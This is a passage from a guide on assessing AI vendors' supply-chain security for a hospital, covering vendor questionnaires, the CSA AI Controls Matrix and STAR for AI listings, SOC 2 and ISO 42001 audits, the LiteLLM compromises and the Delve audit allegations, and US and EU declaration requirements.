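The contract should name the exact model version, including how many bits the host uses to store each weight, and require notice before any change. It should also say how long the host keeps prompts, who can read them and which subcontractors receive them. The vendor can't test from outside how the host handles prompts, so it has to rely on the host's answers to a security questionnaire and any supporting documents.

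## Vendor risk questionnaires and the evidence behind the answers

A security questionnaire is a list of questions that a buyer sends to a supplier, usually before signing a contract and then once a year. In the hospital's chain, the vendor would send one to its cloud host, and the hospital would send one to the vendor. The answers are only written declarations, but they help the buyer find out which attestations exist, who made them and who checked them. Unless the hospital asks, it may not learn that the specialist firm signs its weights or that the vendor has stopped checking the signature.

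A questionnaire also covers practices that produce no file to sign. A signature on a model doesn't show whether the vendor cancels an engineer's access on the day they leave, or whether the host deletes prompts when it promised to.

The main weakness of a vendor risk questionnaire is that the vendor is describing itself while trying to make a sale. The answers also describe the vendor only on the day it completes the form. If it completes an annual questionnaire on 1 March and moves to a cheaper host in May, the buyer's records will list the old host until the following March. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, argues that annual questionnaires and audits don't show buyers how a vendor's risk changes between reviews.

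### The AI Controls Matrix and its questionnaire

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, publishes a free questionnaire for AI services called the AI-CAIQ. Its questions follow the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security measures, or controls, for companies that supply or use AI. According to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), the current matrix has 247 controls in 18 domains, four more controls than the 2025 edition, and the questionnaire has 320 questions.

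One domain, Model Security, has 13 controls. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) gives their full text, and several bear directly on handoffs:

- MDS-02: scan model files for vulnerabilities and attacks at every handover.
- MDS-08: recompute the digests of model checkpoints at least once a year, or after any change of hands.
- MDS-09: sign models, and verify the signature whenever a model changes hands or a program loads it from storage.
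- MDS-13: use secure file formats for models.

On its own, MDS-08 could leave an altered file unnoticed for a year. MDS-09 is much stronger because it requires a check at each load, but it combines signing and verifying in one control. A vendor may do only one of them, so a buyer should ask about each separately. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* lists the Model Security domain among the additions in version 1.1, but Bregkou says the first edition already had it. A supplier that completed the 2025 questionnaire should therefore have answers on that domain.

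#### Five roles, and who owns each control

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines five roles and assigns its controls to them. The last column of the table applies these roles to the hospital's supply chain.

| Role | What it does | Who has it in the hospital's chain |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops, trains and distributes original or fine-tuned models | The laboratory and the specialist firm |
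| Orchestrated service provider | Runs platforms that integrate and govern models | The cloud host, for the hosted model |
| Application provider | Builds applications that use models | The software vendor |
| Cloud service provider | Supplies the underlying cloud infrastructure | The cloud host |
| AI customer | Uses the AI service or application | The hospital |

The matrix has no separate role for data suppliers, model hubs or package maintainers, so the buyer has to ask the companies that use them. Its definitions don't mention converting or quantizing a model. The vendor in this chain quantizes the specialist firm's weights, so it should answer the questions for model providers about that step as well as its own questions.

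A control can have one owner or several. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) makes the model provider responsible for most of the work of securing training, but it shares responsibility for configuration and logging with the cloud provider. Model providers and application providers share responsibility for scanning model files. A model provider should scan the model after training and before storing it, so that it has a record of a clean starting point. The customer's role in securing training is to check the provider's contract terms, certifications and audit reports.

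Shared ownership makes a bare "yes" ambiguous. A vendor that answers "yes" when asked whether somebody scans the model for malicious code may mean its own scan or one that it believes the specialist firm runs. Under control STA-05 of the matrix, customers should review their suppliers' statements of who owns what. The hospital can ask the vendor to write "we do this", "our supplier does this" or "you do this" beside every answer.

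In the auditing guide for customers, the steps for several Model Security controls describe the application provider's work, so a customer needs to identify those steps before using the guide. Under MDS-10, for example, the auditor is supposed to confirm that monitoring results reach the customers who use the application. The hospital can't do the underlying monitoring, but it can turn such steps into questions for the vendor.

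A supplier may offer a certificate instead of completing the form. In Bregkou's comparison, ISO 42001 fully covers 145 of the matrix's 247 controls (59%), so the buyer could limit its questions to the other 102. AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, fully covers 70. Bregkou explains that most of what it omits is ordinary company security, which it deliberately leaves to other standards. But it also omits secure model formats and a bill of materials for the service, so a buyer should still ask an AIUC-1 holder about both. These comparisons come from CSA, which has an interest in showing that its matrix adds something.

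### The SIG and HECVAT

Many buyers already use a general questionnaire that covers AI among other subjects. One such questionnaire, the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG), dates from 2005 and comes from Shared Assessments, which Rescana describes as a consortium formed by major banks and audit firms. A supplier answers one standard set of questions and reuses the answers with many customers. Users need a licence for the SIG, whereas the AI-CAIQ is free.

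Shared Assessments released the 2026 edition of its SIG questionnaire in September 2025. Its *Coming Soon* says the edition refers to ISO 42001 so that buyers can assess how a supplier manages data collection, training, deployment and monitoring. Mitratech licenses the questionnaire and sells it as part of its software. Its *SIG 2026* says the edition added no new risk domains but made AI governance a standard requirement. In March 2026, Shared Assessments began moving the SIG from an Excel workbook to an online platform, with the same content (Shared Assessments, 2026).

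The 2026 workbook can also lock a completed questionnaire so that nobody changes the answers. This is useful in a dispute about what the supplier said, but it doesn't make the answers more likely to be true.

Shared Assessments now belongs to OneTrust, which sells risk-management software. Shared Assessments' *Preserving Trust* (2026) promises that it will remain independent and accountable to its members. Buyers who use a OneTrust competitor's software have reason to watch whether Shared Assessments keeps that promise, since the SIG's value depends on suppliers and buyers everywhere using the same form.

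Colleges and universities use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT) to assess suppliers. EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* lists version 4.1.6 as current in 2026 and says the fourth version added questions on AI and privacy. UpGuard, a security company, reports that the AI questions cover the data used to train models, whether an institution can keep its data out of training, and how open the supplier is about its AI inventing answers. A full assessment has roughly 250 to 270 questions, but a low-risk supplier needs to answer only about 61.

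Colleges and universities can use and adapt HECVAT for free, and their suppliers can use it when dealing with them. Everyone else needs EDUCAUSE's permission. A hospital that belongs to a university might qualify, but the hospital in this example would probably do better with the AI-CAIQ, which seems to cover signatures and digests in more detail than HECVAT does, judging by UpGuard's summary of HECVAT.

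Reading hundreds of answers takes time, so some buyers now use AI for it. In August 2026, EDUCAUSE (2026) held a session on the uses and risks of generative AI for analysing HECVAT responses and suggesting follow-up questions. An AI tool can find vague or contradictory answers, but it can't tell from the text alone that a clear and consistent answer is false.

### What a STAR for AI listing certifies

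The Cloud Security Alliance runs a public registry called STAR, where suppliers publish their assessments. The alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the two levels of its AI programme, STAR for AI.

| Listing | Who assessed the supplier | What the listing shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | The supplier itself, using the AI-CAIQ | The supplier has published its answers | Whether the answers are true |
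| Level 1 with the Valid-AI-ted badge | The supplier, with automated scoring of its answers | The answers reached a passing score | Whether the supplier does what it wrote |
| Level 2 | An independent assessor | Somebody outside the company assessed its controls | Which model files the service runs |

CSA's page refers to "STAR for AI Level 1 certification", but no outsider audits a Level 1 supplier. The listing is therefore only a declaration in ISO/IEC 17000's terms. A buyer who sees "STAR certified" in a sales presentation should look up the level.

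The badge addresses the varying quality of Level 1 submissions, which readers often had to interpret, according to THE Journal's *Cloud Security Auditing Tool Uses AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* (2025). The tool scores each domain and suggests improvements. When the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) launched it for cloud questionnaires, members could resubmit as often as they liked and non-members ten times. A supplier could therefore keep rewriting its answers until they passed, without changing its security. CSA hopes eventually to score live evidence from suppliers' logs and system settings, which would be much harder to improve by rewriting.

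A Level 1 listing still has some value because the answers are public. A former employee or a competitor can notice a false one, and the hospital can read them before sending its own questions. Level 2 adds an outside assessment to an ISO certification or a SOC 2 engagement, and its value depends on the scope and quality of that assessment.

### Getting from an answer to evidence

CSA's advice for using the matrix is to scope, select, implement and assess. A buyer who wants to know whether the answers are true needs a longer procedure:

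1. Scope by role. The hospital lists the AI systems it uses and the role each supplier has, then selects the questions for that role. A supplier that never receives patient notes can have a much shorter form.
2. Ask for facts. "Do you verify model signatures?" invites a "yes". "Whose signature do you require, and when did you last reject a file?" needs somebody at the vendor to look up the answer.
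3. Require evidence with each answer. The form should have a field for it, and "we have none" should be an acceptable entry. CSA's auditing guide tells customers to back up suppliers' assurances about training security with certifications, audits or outside assessments "rather than self-attestation", by which it means the supplier's unsupported word. Its list omits signed statements about files, which a buyer should add.
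4. Check the evidence. An attestation goes through the acceptance procedure for signatures and digests. Somebody has to read an audit report for its dates and scope. For a practice with no document behind it, the hospital can ask for a demonstration.
5. Ask about the supplier's own suppliers. The vendor should list them and say what evidence it holds from each one. Where a supplier further up the chain handles patient notes, the hospital may want a contractual right to audit that supplier too, which CSA's guide also suggests.
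6. Set a date and a list of events for asking again. CSA recommends yearly reviews and a further one after "significant changes", but the supplier may not consider a change significant. The hospital can define the term to include a new model version, host or subcontractor, a change in who signs the model, a security incident, and a change of ownership.
7. Write the important answers into the contract. A false answer then becomes a breach of contract as well as an embarrassment.

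Attaching the answers to the contract often gives less protection than buyers expect. ISACA notes that contracts typically limit the supplier's liability to an amount that is low compared with the cost of a security incident. Suppose the vendor's contract caps its liability at one year's fees, $200,000, and a false answer leads to a breach that costs the hospital $3 million. The hospital can recover at most 7% of its loss. It should negotiate a higher cap for a few answers, such as who receives patient notes, instead of attaching all 320 answers to a contract with a low cap.

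The contract also has to require the vendor to report the events in step 6 within a set time, such as ten days, so the hospital doesn't have to wait for the next form to learn about them.

### Ten questions about handoffs

The hospital can send the questions below to its vendor. They are based on the matrix's model-security and supply-chain controls, but the answers should include names, digests and dates. The good answers use the invented digests from earlier, 52c8 for the specialist firm's weights and c3d9 for the vendor's quantized version.

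| Question | Weak answer | Good answer | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which models does the product use, and who made each version? | "Leading language models" | "The summarizer runs c3d9, which we quantized from the specialist firm's 52c8. One other feature calls a hosted model, version named below." | A signed bill of materials whose digests match the deployed files |
| 2. Whose signature do you require on model files, and when do you check it? | "All our models are signed" | "The firm's release workflow. We check at download and at every load." | Results of the latest checks, and a live test in which the checker rejects an altered file |
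| 3. What has changed since the model's maker signed it? | "We optimized it for speed" | "We quantized it with this program version and these settings, and changed nothing else." | A signed record of the quantization that somebody else can repeat |
| 4. Whose data did the fine-tuning use, and with what permission? | "Ethically sourced data" | "Notes from this data supplier, under this licence. The laboratory doesn't disclose the data behind the original weights." | The data supplier's signed claim and the licence; nothing settles the laboratory's part |
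| 5. Which test results apply to the exact model we will use? | "It scores 92% on clinical tests" | "The firm tested c3d9 in August and it scored 88%. The 92% was for 52c8." | A signed result that names c3d9, and the hospital's own trial |
| 6. What do you do when a package arrives without the provenance it used to have? | "We scan every package" | "We quarantine it until a named engineer decides. This happened seven times last year." | The records of those seven cases |
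| 7. How would you notice if the host replaced the hosted model? | "Our host is certified" | "The host offers no hardware attestation, so we log the model name and run a monthly test." | The log and the monthly scores |
| 8. Who receives our patient notes, for how long, and can they train on them? | "We take privacy very seriously" | "Only the host. It must delete them after 30 days and may not train on them." | The contract with the host and its audit report; no signature proves deletion |
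| 9. Which of your suppliers' claims have you accepted without evidence? | "None" | "The laboratory's account of its training data, and the host's deletion of prompts." | The vendor's list of suppliers, with the evidence it holds from each |
| 10. If a supplier withdraws a model or package, how soon can you tell us where it is running? | "We have a robust incident process" | "Within one working day. Our last drill took five hours." | A search, while the hospital watches, for a digest that the hospital chooses |

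Several of the good answers admit a gap. If a vendor answers question 7 by saying that its host offers no attestation, the hospital can decide whether a monthly test is enough. The answer "none" to question 9 is a warning sign, because nobody outside the laboratory can check the account of its training data. A vendor that claims to have evidence for everything either hasn't looked closely or isn't telling the truth.

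The live tests in questions 2 and 10 take perhaps an hour on a video call. They are harder to fake than a document, and they often show whether the person who wrote the answer has ever done the task.

### Scoring the hospital's vendor

Many buyers still use forms with yes-or-no questions and add up the answers. Suppose the hospital sends one with 20 questions and the vendor answers "yes" to all of them, a perfect score. The hospital then looks for evidence. It can check 6 answers by attestation and 5 by audit report, and has nothing for the other 9. If it gives these groups weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, the score is:

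(6 × 1) + (5 × 0.5) + (9 × 0) = 8.5 out of 20

The vendor's score fell from 100% to 42.5%, although nobody found a false answer. The new score measures how much of the vendor's account the hospital can confirm, not how secure the vendor is. A careful company with poor paperwork would also score badly.

The weights are ordered by the strength of the evidence. An attestation about a specific file that the hospital or its named verifier has checked is better evidence than an auditor's general opinion, and either is better than an unsupported "yes". The exact numbers are arbitrary, and the table shows how the score changes with other values.

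| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| Original weights | 8.5 out of 20 (42.5%) |
| Audit reports count 0.25 | 7.25 out of 20 (36%) |
| Audit reports count 0.75 | 9.75 out of 20 (49%) |
| Unsupported answers count 0.25 | 10.75 out of 20 (54%) |
| Two of the six attestations contain claims that nobody can test, and count 0.5 | 7.5 out of 20 (37.5%) |
| The form has five more questions, all of which attestations can answer | 13.5 out of 25 (54%) |

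The last row is the most worrying because the score rises by more than 11 points while the vendor's security stays the same. A supplier that can influence the questions will prefer ones about package signatures to ones about who reads patient notes.

Giving unsupported answers a weight of zero is harsh, but it means a vendor gains nothing by bluffing, since honestly answering "no" to those nine questions gives the same 8.5. But an unsupported answer is worth more if the contract makes the vendor pay for a false one, and a weight of zero doesn't account for that. It also penalizes the vendor for practices that rarely produce independent evidence.

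Giving attested answers full weight can be too generous. TanStack's malicious packages came with valid attestations, so an attested answer deserves full weight only if the attestation covers the question and the hospital can test the claim.

The sum also lets a strong answer compensate for a weak one. The vendor could have excellent evidence on its software packages and none on what the host does with patient notes, and the total would not show it. The hospital should pick a few questions that the vendor must pass whatever its total, such as questions 2 and 8 in the list above. For the rest, the three counts (6, 5 and 9) and a list of the nine unsupported answers are more useful than the total, because the hospital can use them to decide what to ask for next. A single score is reasonable for tracking one vendor from year to year if the questions and weights stay the same.

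### Whether questionnaires predict breaches

Data on which answers go with fewer incidents would give better weights, and insurers have some. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* describes how the insurance broker matched companies' answers to its self-assessment questionnaire, which has hundreds of questions, with its cyber insurance claims records. Its analysts then calculated a "signal strength" for each control, based on how much it seemed to reduce the chance of an incident.

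The strongest result was for automated hardening, which automatically applies secure settings to servers and other systems. Marsh McLennan (2023) reports that companies that used it were nearly six times less likely to have a cyber incident than those that didn't. Most controls will show smaller differences. In a 2025 follow-up, companies that regularly practised their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident, according to Actuarial Post's *Incident response planning is a key cybersecurity control*. If 8 in 100 companies without drills had such an incident, about 7 in 100 companies with drills would. Response planning still ranked fourth among the controls in the study.

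These studies are the best evidence that self-reported answers carry some information. They don't show that the controls caused the difference, because a company that automates system hardening is probably better run in other ways too. Insurance Portal quotes the researchers as saying that the basic practices "correlated highly" with fewer incidents and that companies "may" reduce their risk by adopting them, which is a fair reading of their data.

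The respondents were also describing themselves to get insurance. A false answer could give the insurer grounds to dispute a claim, so they had a reason to be accurate. A supplier answering a customer has less to lose from a false answer unless the answer is in the contract, so the results may not hold for vendor questionnaires. None of the Marsh studies covered model signatures or other controls specific to AI.

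Buyers seem to doubt the answers they get. In a 2020 survey of 154 people who manage supplier risk, 84% of the companies with a programme for it used questionnaires. Help Net Security's *The current state of third-party risk management* reports that 81% of companies said at least three-quarters of their vendors claimed perfect compliance, but only 14% were highly confident in their vendors. RiskRecon, a security company that sells a competing way to assess vendors, ran the survey with the Cyentia Institute.

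Even with that conflict of interest, the figure for perfect compliance points to a basic problem, which is that identical answers don't help a buyer compare suppliers, even if they are all true. If 90 of a hospital's 100 suppliers give the same perfect answers and 5 of those 90 later have a breach, the hospital could not have identified those 5 from the form. Asking for evidence reveals differences, since two vendors with 20 "yes" answers will rarely have the same documents to support them.

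An alternative to questionnaires is to measure vendors from outside, for example by scanning the systems they expose to the internet. Intelligent Insurer's *New Marsh study finds link between cybersecurity incidents and ratings* (2022) reports that 14 measurements by BitSight, which sells security ratings, correlated with incidents. Marsh McLennan chose the study's method independently. Such scans need no cooperation from the vendor and can run every day, but they can't show whether the vendor verifies a model before loading it.

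ISACA says that most supplier-risk programmes were designed to document compliance, not to prevent breaches, and cites a report that linked 30% of breaches to third parties. That figure shows that suppliers matter, but not that questionnaires fail, because it includes no comparison with companies that don't use them. *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk* (2025), an article on the Cloud Security Alliance's own website, argues that questionnaires take suppliers' staff away from security work that would make a real difference, though it accepts that they were once the best option available.

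Defenders of the questionnaires mostly argue for them on other grounds. Shared Assessments says the SIG removes duplicated work and clarifies communication between suppliers and assessors, which could be true even if the answers predicted nothing. Rescana, which sells assessment software, treats the SIG as one input and compares the answers with evidence it gathers independently. CSA has responded to uneven self-assessments with automated scoring and independent assessment at Level 2. These replies are compatible with much of the criticism, since few people on either side defend relying on the answers alone.

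None of these studies counts later breaches among suppliers that answered a buyer's questionnaire, or tests whether answers backed by evidence predict breaches better than answers without it. A group of hospitals could collect that data by pooling its suppliers' answers, the evidence behind them and any later incidents. If the group had 500 suppliers and 4% of them had an incident each year, it would record only 20 incidents a year, so it would need several years to test more than a few questions.

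## Audit reports and declarations required by law

When the hospital scored its vendor, an answer backed by an audit report earned half as much as one backed by an attestation. An audit report is more credible than the vendor's own word only because an outsider examined the company, so its value depends on who the outsider was and how much they examined. The hospital doesn't have to negotiate for declarations that the law requires, and a regulator may be able to punish a false one.

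### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria for SOC 2. A company that wants a report describes its system and controls in writing, and its management asserts that the controls meet the criteria. The company then pays an accounting firm to test the controls and give an opinion. Every report covers security, and the company decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. US states license accounting firms, while the AICPA writes the standards and runs a programme in which firms review each other's work. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* is therefore imprecise when it describes the firms as accredited by the AICPA.

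A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked over a past period, usually three to twelve months. The auditor normally tests a sample. If the vendor cancelled access late for 5% of departing employees, an auditor who checks 25 departures at random has a 28% chance of finding no late cases (0.95^25 ≈ 0.28).

The SOC 2 criteria describe results, and each company designs its own controls to achieve them. A vendor can therefore get a clean SOC 2 report without any control that checks the signature on a model.

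ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. An annex lists 38 controls, including ones on data provenance and on dividing responsibility with suppliers. The organisation writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it uses and explains why it leaves out the others. A certification body then examines the documents and what the organisation does in practice.

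| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company under examination | The company under examination |
| Who examines | A licensed accounting firm | A certification body, which a national accreditation body may supervise |
| Subject | Controls over security and any other chosen subjects | The management of AI work |
| Period | One date (Type 1) or a past period (Type 2) | Three years, with yearly follow-up audits |
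| What the buyer receives | A detailed report with tests and results, usually under a confidentiality agreement | A certificate with a short statement of scope |

An ISO certificate contains no test results, so the hospital should also ask for the statement of applicability. For example, a buyer can't tell from IBM's certificate for Granite which controls IBM left out.

### Reading a report for what it leaves out

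In Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, the law firm Jackson Lewis recommends asking what is in scope, when the testing was done, what has changed since and how independent the auditor was. The table applies these questions to an invented Type 2 report that the hospital receives from its vendor on 1 November 2026.

| Part of the report | What the hospital reads | What the report leaves out |
|---|---|---|
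| Opinion | Unqualified, meaning that the auditor had no major reservations | Minor failures, which appear only in the test results |
| Period | 1 October 2025 to 31 March 2026 | The last seven months, including a move to a new host in May |
| System description | "The summarizer web application" | The machines on which the vendor quantizes the model |
| Subcontractors | The cloud host is "carved out" | Every control at the host, such as deleting prompts |
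| Customer's duties | Customers must remove their own former users | Whether the hospital does so |
| Tests of supplier controls | "Inspected the vendor list and noted an annual review" | Whether anyone verifies the specialist firm's signature |
| Exceptions | 2 of 25 departing employees kept access too long | How many there were among the departures that the auditor didn't sample |

The entry on supplier controls probably deserves the most attention. According to TechInformed, the AICPA has pointed to criterion CC 9.2 as the place to report that a company's vendor management isn't working. A reader can check the tests listed under it to see what the auditor did.

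Vendors often cover the seven-month gap with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since the audit period ended. No auditor has tested that statement, so it should be scored as a written declaration. The hospital can get the host's part from the host's own report and ask the vendor to include the quantization machines in next year's audit.

### The LiteLLM compromise

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. LiteLLM is an AI gateway that gives developers a single interface to more than 100 models. TechInformed reports that the company's website described it as certified under SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, the standard for managing information security.

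Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company, traced the attack in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) to Trivy, a security scanner in LiteLLM's release pipeline. Trivy's maintainer, Aqua Security, said an attacker had published malicious Trivy releases on 19 March. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a known version, so the pipeline ran a malicious release. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, which also held long-lived passwords for publishing to PyPI. The malicious scanner took the passwords, and the attackers used them to publish their own versions of LiteLLM.

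Those versions collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. NHS Digital warned that the malware ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes the company's first report to PyPI. According to TechInformed, a bug in the malware caused a crash that exposed it.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. Dholakia and Jaff give about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital says the packages were uploaded at 10:39 UTC and PyPI quarantined them at 13:38. PyPI recorded about 3.5 million downloads of LiteLLM on one day at the end of March. At that rate, users would download about 97,000 copies in 40 minutes and 435,000 in almost three hours, although many would be older, clean versions. Anyone searching installation logs should use the longer window.

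An audit couldn't have ruled out this attack, because Trivy's bad releases appeared five days before it and no report on an earlier period could have covered them. A good auditor might have criticised the stored passwords, but only if the release pipeline was in scope.

LiteLLM responded by separating the steps of its pipeline, starting to replace its passwords with short-lived credentials and preparing to sign releases with cosign. It also decided to repeat its certification, and Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would work with Vanta, which sells compliance software, and look for independent auditors. The company announced on 8 September, according to the dates in LiteLLM (2026), that its new SOC 2 Type 2 report was ready. *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* does not include the report's period or scope, so a buyer has to find both in the report.

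Forty-three days later, on 21 October, attackers compromised LiteLLM again. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. The release also reached the company's container registries, which the March attack had not reached. Because the pipeline itself signed the malicious version, as at TanStack, a buyer who held the new audit report and checked the signature could still have installed it.

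### The allegations against Delve

According to TechInformed, TechCrunch reported on 26 March that Delve, a start-up whose software prepares companies for audits, had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification. By then Delve faced fraud accusations unrelated to the malware.

About a week earlier, an anonymous writer who says their employer was a Delve client alleged that Delve's software supplied minutes for board meetings that never took place, and that it published a page describing the client's security measures before the client had done any work (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). The most serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, and that the audit firms signed them without genuine checks.

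DeepDelver also reports that Delve first offered SOC 2 for $15,000 and eventually agreed to $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack). If that account is accurate, the testers could have earned at most $30 an hour, even if the two audits and the software cost nothing. Buyers can ask a vendor what it paid for its report, which they can't otherwise see.

Part of the evidence comes from a leaked spreadsheet that led to hundreds of client reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical text, including the same grammatical errors, and that the auditors' conclusions in all 259 Type 2 reports were identical, with the same word missing.

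In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denies the claims and says that it issues no reports, that independent auditors test the controls and write the final opinions, and that its ready-made minutes are templates for customers to edit. It adds that standard controls lead to similar reports. In the later *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik admitted that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. He said Delve was dropping audit firms that didn't meet its standards, offering free repeat audits and stopping any automation that touched the auditors' work. He also accused an attacker of becoming a customer under false pretences to steal the data behind a smear campaign.

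Identical wording is weaker evidence than it looks, because the AICPA publishes model text for auditors' opinions, so honest firms' opinions also read alike. The same missing word in several reports suggests that they came from one template, but it doesn't show that nobody ran the tests. The claim that conclusions existed before the observation period ended would be much more damaging if proven, because auditors can't know test results in advance. Delve confirms that it gave customers a draft report before the auditors tested the controls, so the dispute is largely about what the draft contained.

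*Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (The Tech, 2026) reports that Delve disappeared from the directory of Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it, and that its founders repeated their denial on 3 April. The allegations were still unproven in May, according to *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026). Even if they are true of Delve's customers in general, LiteLLM's own report may not have been false, and a better one might not have stopped the attack.

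### Checking the auditor

Whoever is right about Delve, the affair raises the question of whether buyers check the reports they receive. Chio, whose company sells software for assessing vendors, argues that buyers look no further once a vendor has a SOC 2 report. Neither he nor IANS measures how often buyers check an auditor, but the way the story came out supports him. According to DeepDelver, clients began to investigate after an anonymous email about the leak, not because a buyer had noticed something wrong in a report. If hundreds of reports really shared the same errors, it seems no buyer had compared two of them and raised the alarm.

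The hospital can check its vendor's auditor in an hour or two:

1. Look up the accounting firm's licence with its state board, and ask for its latest peer review. For an ISO certificate, search IAF CertSearch, a public database of accredited certificates.
2. Ask whether the firm has any business relationship with the company that supplied the vendor's compliance software, and how many clients it audits each year. IANS recommends both questions.
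3. Ask the auditor, not the vendor, who designed the tests and when the firm wrote its conclusions.
4. Compare the report with another supplier's report from the same firm. Similar control descriptions are normal, but identical test results are not.
5. Choose five controls at random and ask the vendor for the evidence behind them.

The last check is the most useful because it tests the vendor and the auditor together.

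### The US form that became optional

In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to obtain a signed statement from software producers that they followed NIST's guidance on secure development. OMB and the cybersecurity agency CISA released a common form for this in March 2024. It is titled "Secure Software Development Attestation Form", but it is only a written declaration. The signer declares, among other things, that the company builds software in secure environments, checks for vulnerabilities and keeps provenance for its code and components as far as feasible. If a producer couldn't sign, an agency needed an extension from OMB to keep using the product, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington.

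On 23 January 2026, OMB withdrew the requirement through memorandum M-26-05. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB director Vought (2026) argued that the old process was "unproven and burdensome", put compliance ahead of security, kept agencies from writing requirements to suit their own risks, and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and adopt their own assurance policies. They may continue to use the form and may require a bill of materials by contract.

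Vought had a point about the form, which never obliged a producer to hand over the provenance it claimed to keep. An agency had a signature but nothing to compare with the files it installed. However, the memo cites no evidence about how well the form worked or what it cost, and doesn't explain how an agency would show that its own method is better.

Lawyers who advise contractors raise practical objections. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* points out that suppliers now have to follow each agency's rules instead of one standard. A company that sells to ten agencies could have to fill out ten different forms. Covington's lawyers question how quickly agencies will develop their own processes, and note that the memo doesn't define "software", although the old policy explicitly included cloud services. Small agencies with few security staff may well keep the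 old form or ask for nothing.

Vought's memo advises that when an agency requests a bill of materials for a cloud service, the document should describe the live production environment. The hospital could use the same wording in its contract, because a list drawn from a test system may not match the software that handles patient notes.

### What EU law makes suppliers declare

EU law requires several declarations that bear on the hospital's chain, and each one stops at a different point.

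#### Model providers

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to give information to companies that plan to build the model into their own AI systems. Annex XII lists the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, licence, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. Providers can withhold trade secrets. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

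If the hospital's vendor sells in the EU, the laboratory must give the vendor this documentation for the hosted model. It may not have to do so for the model whose weights it publishes, because the Act exempts free and open-source models from this duty unless they are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". The laboratory would still have to publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy.

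The specialist firm probably owes no Annex XII documents either. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Fine-tuning on clinical notes would take far less. The vendor has to obtain the firm's claims by contract, as in the acceptance policy.

Annex XII also requires no digest or signature, so the laboratory should add the release's root digest to the document and sign it.

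#### Component suppliers

Under Article 25, companies that supply components, tools or services for a high-risk AI system must sign a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement sets out the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, except for suppliers of general-purpose models. An organisation that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes on the provider's duties. The hospital could take on these duties if it offers the summarizer to other clinics under its own brand.

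These rules would have applied from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as some medical devices. Until then, the vendor can ask its suppliers to agree to the same terms voluntarily. The agreement could name the attestations the supplier must deliver, since the Act leaves the details to the two sides.

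#### Products with digital elements

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must exercise due diligence over third-party components, including open-source ones, and draw up a machine-readable bill of materials. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours.

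The bill of materials needs to cover only the top-level dependencies. A manufacturer that listed only the 48 projects in the AI stack that Cesarano and Monperrus studied would name about 0.4% of the packages. Even a full bill of materials for LiteLLM would normally omit Trivy, which ran in LiteLLM's pipeline but wasn't part of the product.

Under the Act, market surveillance authorities can demand the document, but buyers have no right to it and can see it only if the manufacturer agrees. The Act excludes medical devices covered by the EU's device rules, and it covers remote services only where they form part of a product. Depending on how regulators classify the summarizer, the hospital might get no benefit from the Act, so it should ask for a complete bill of materials in its contract.

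### US states and the turn to outside auditors

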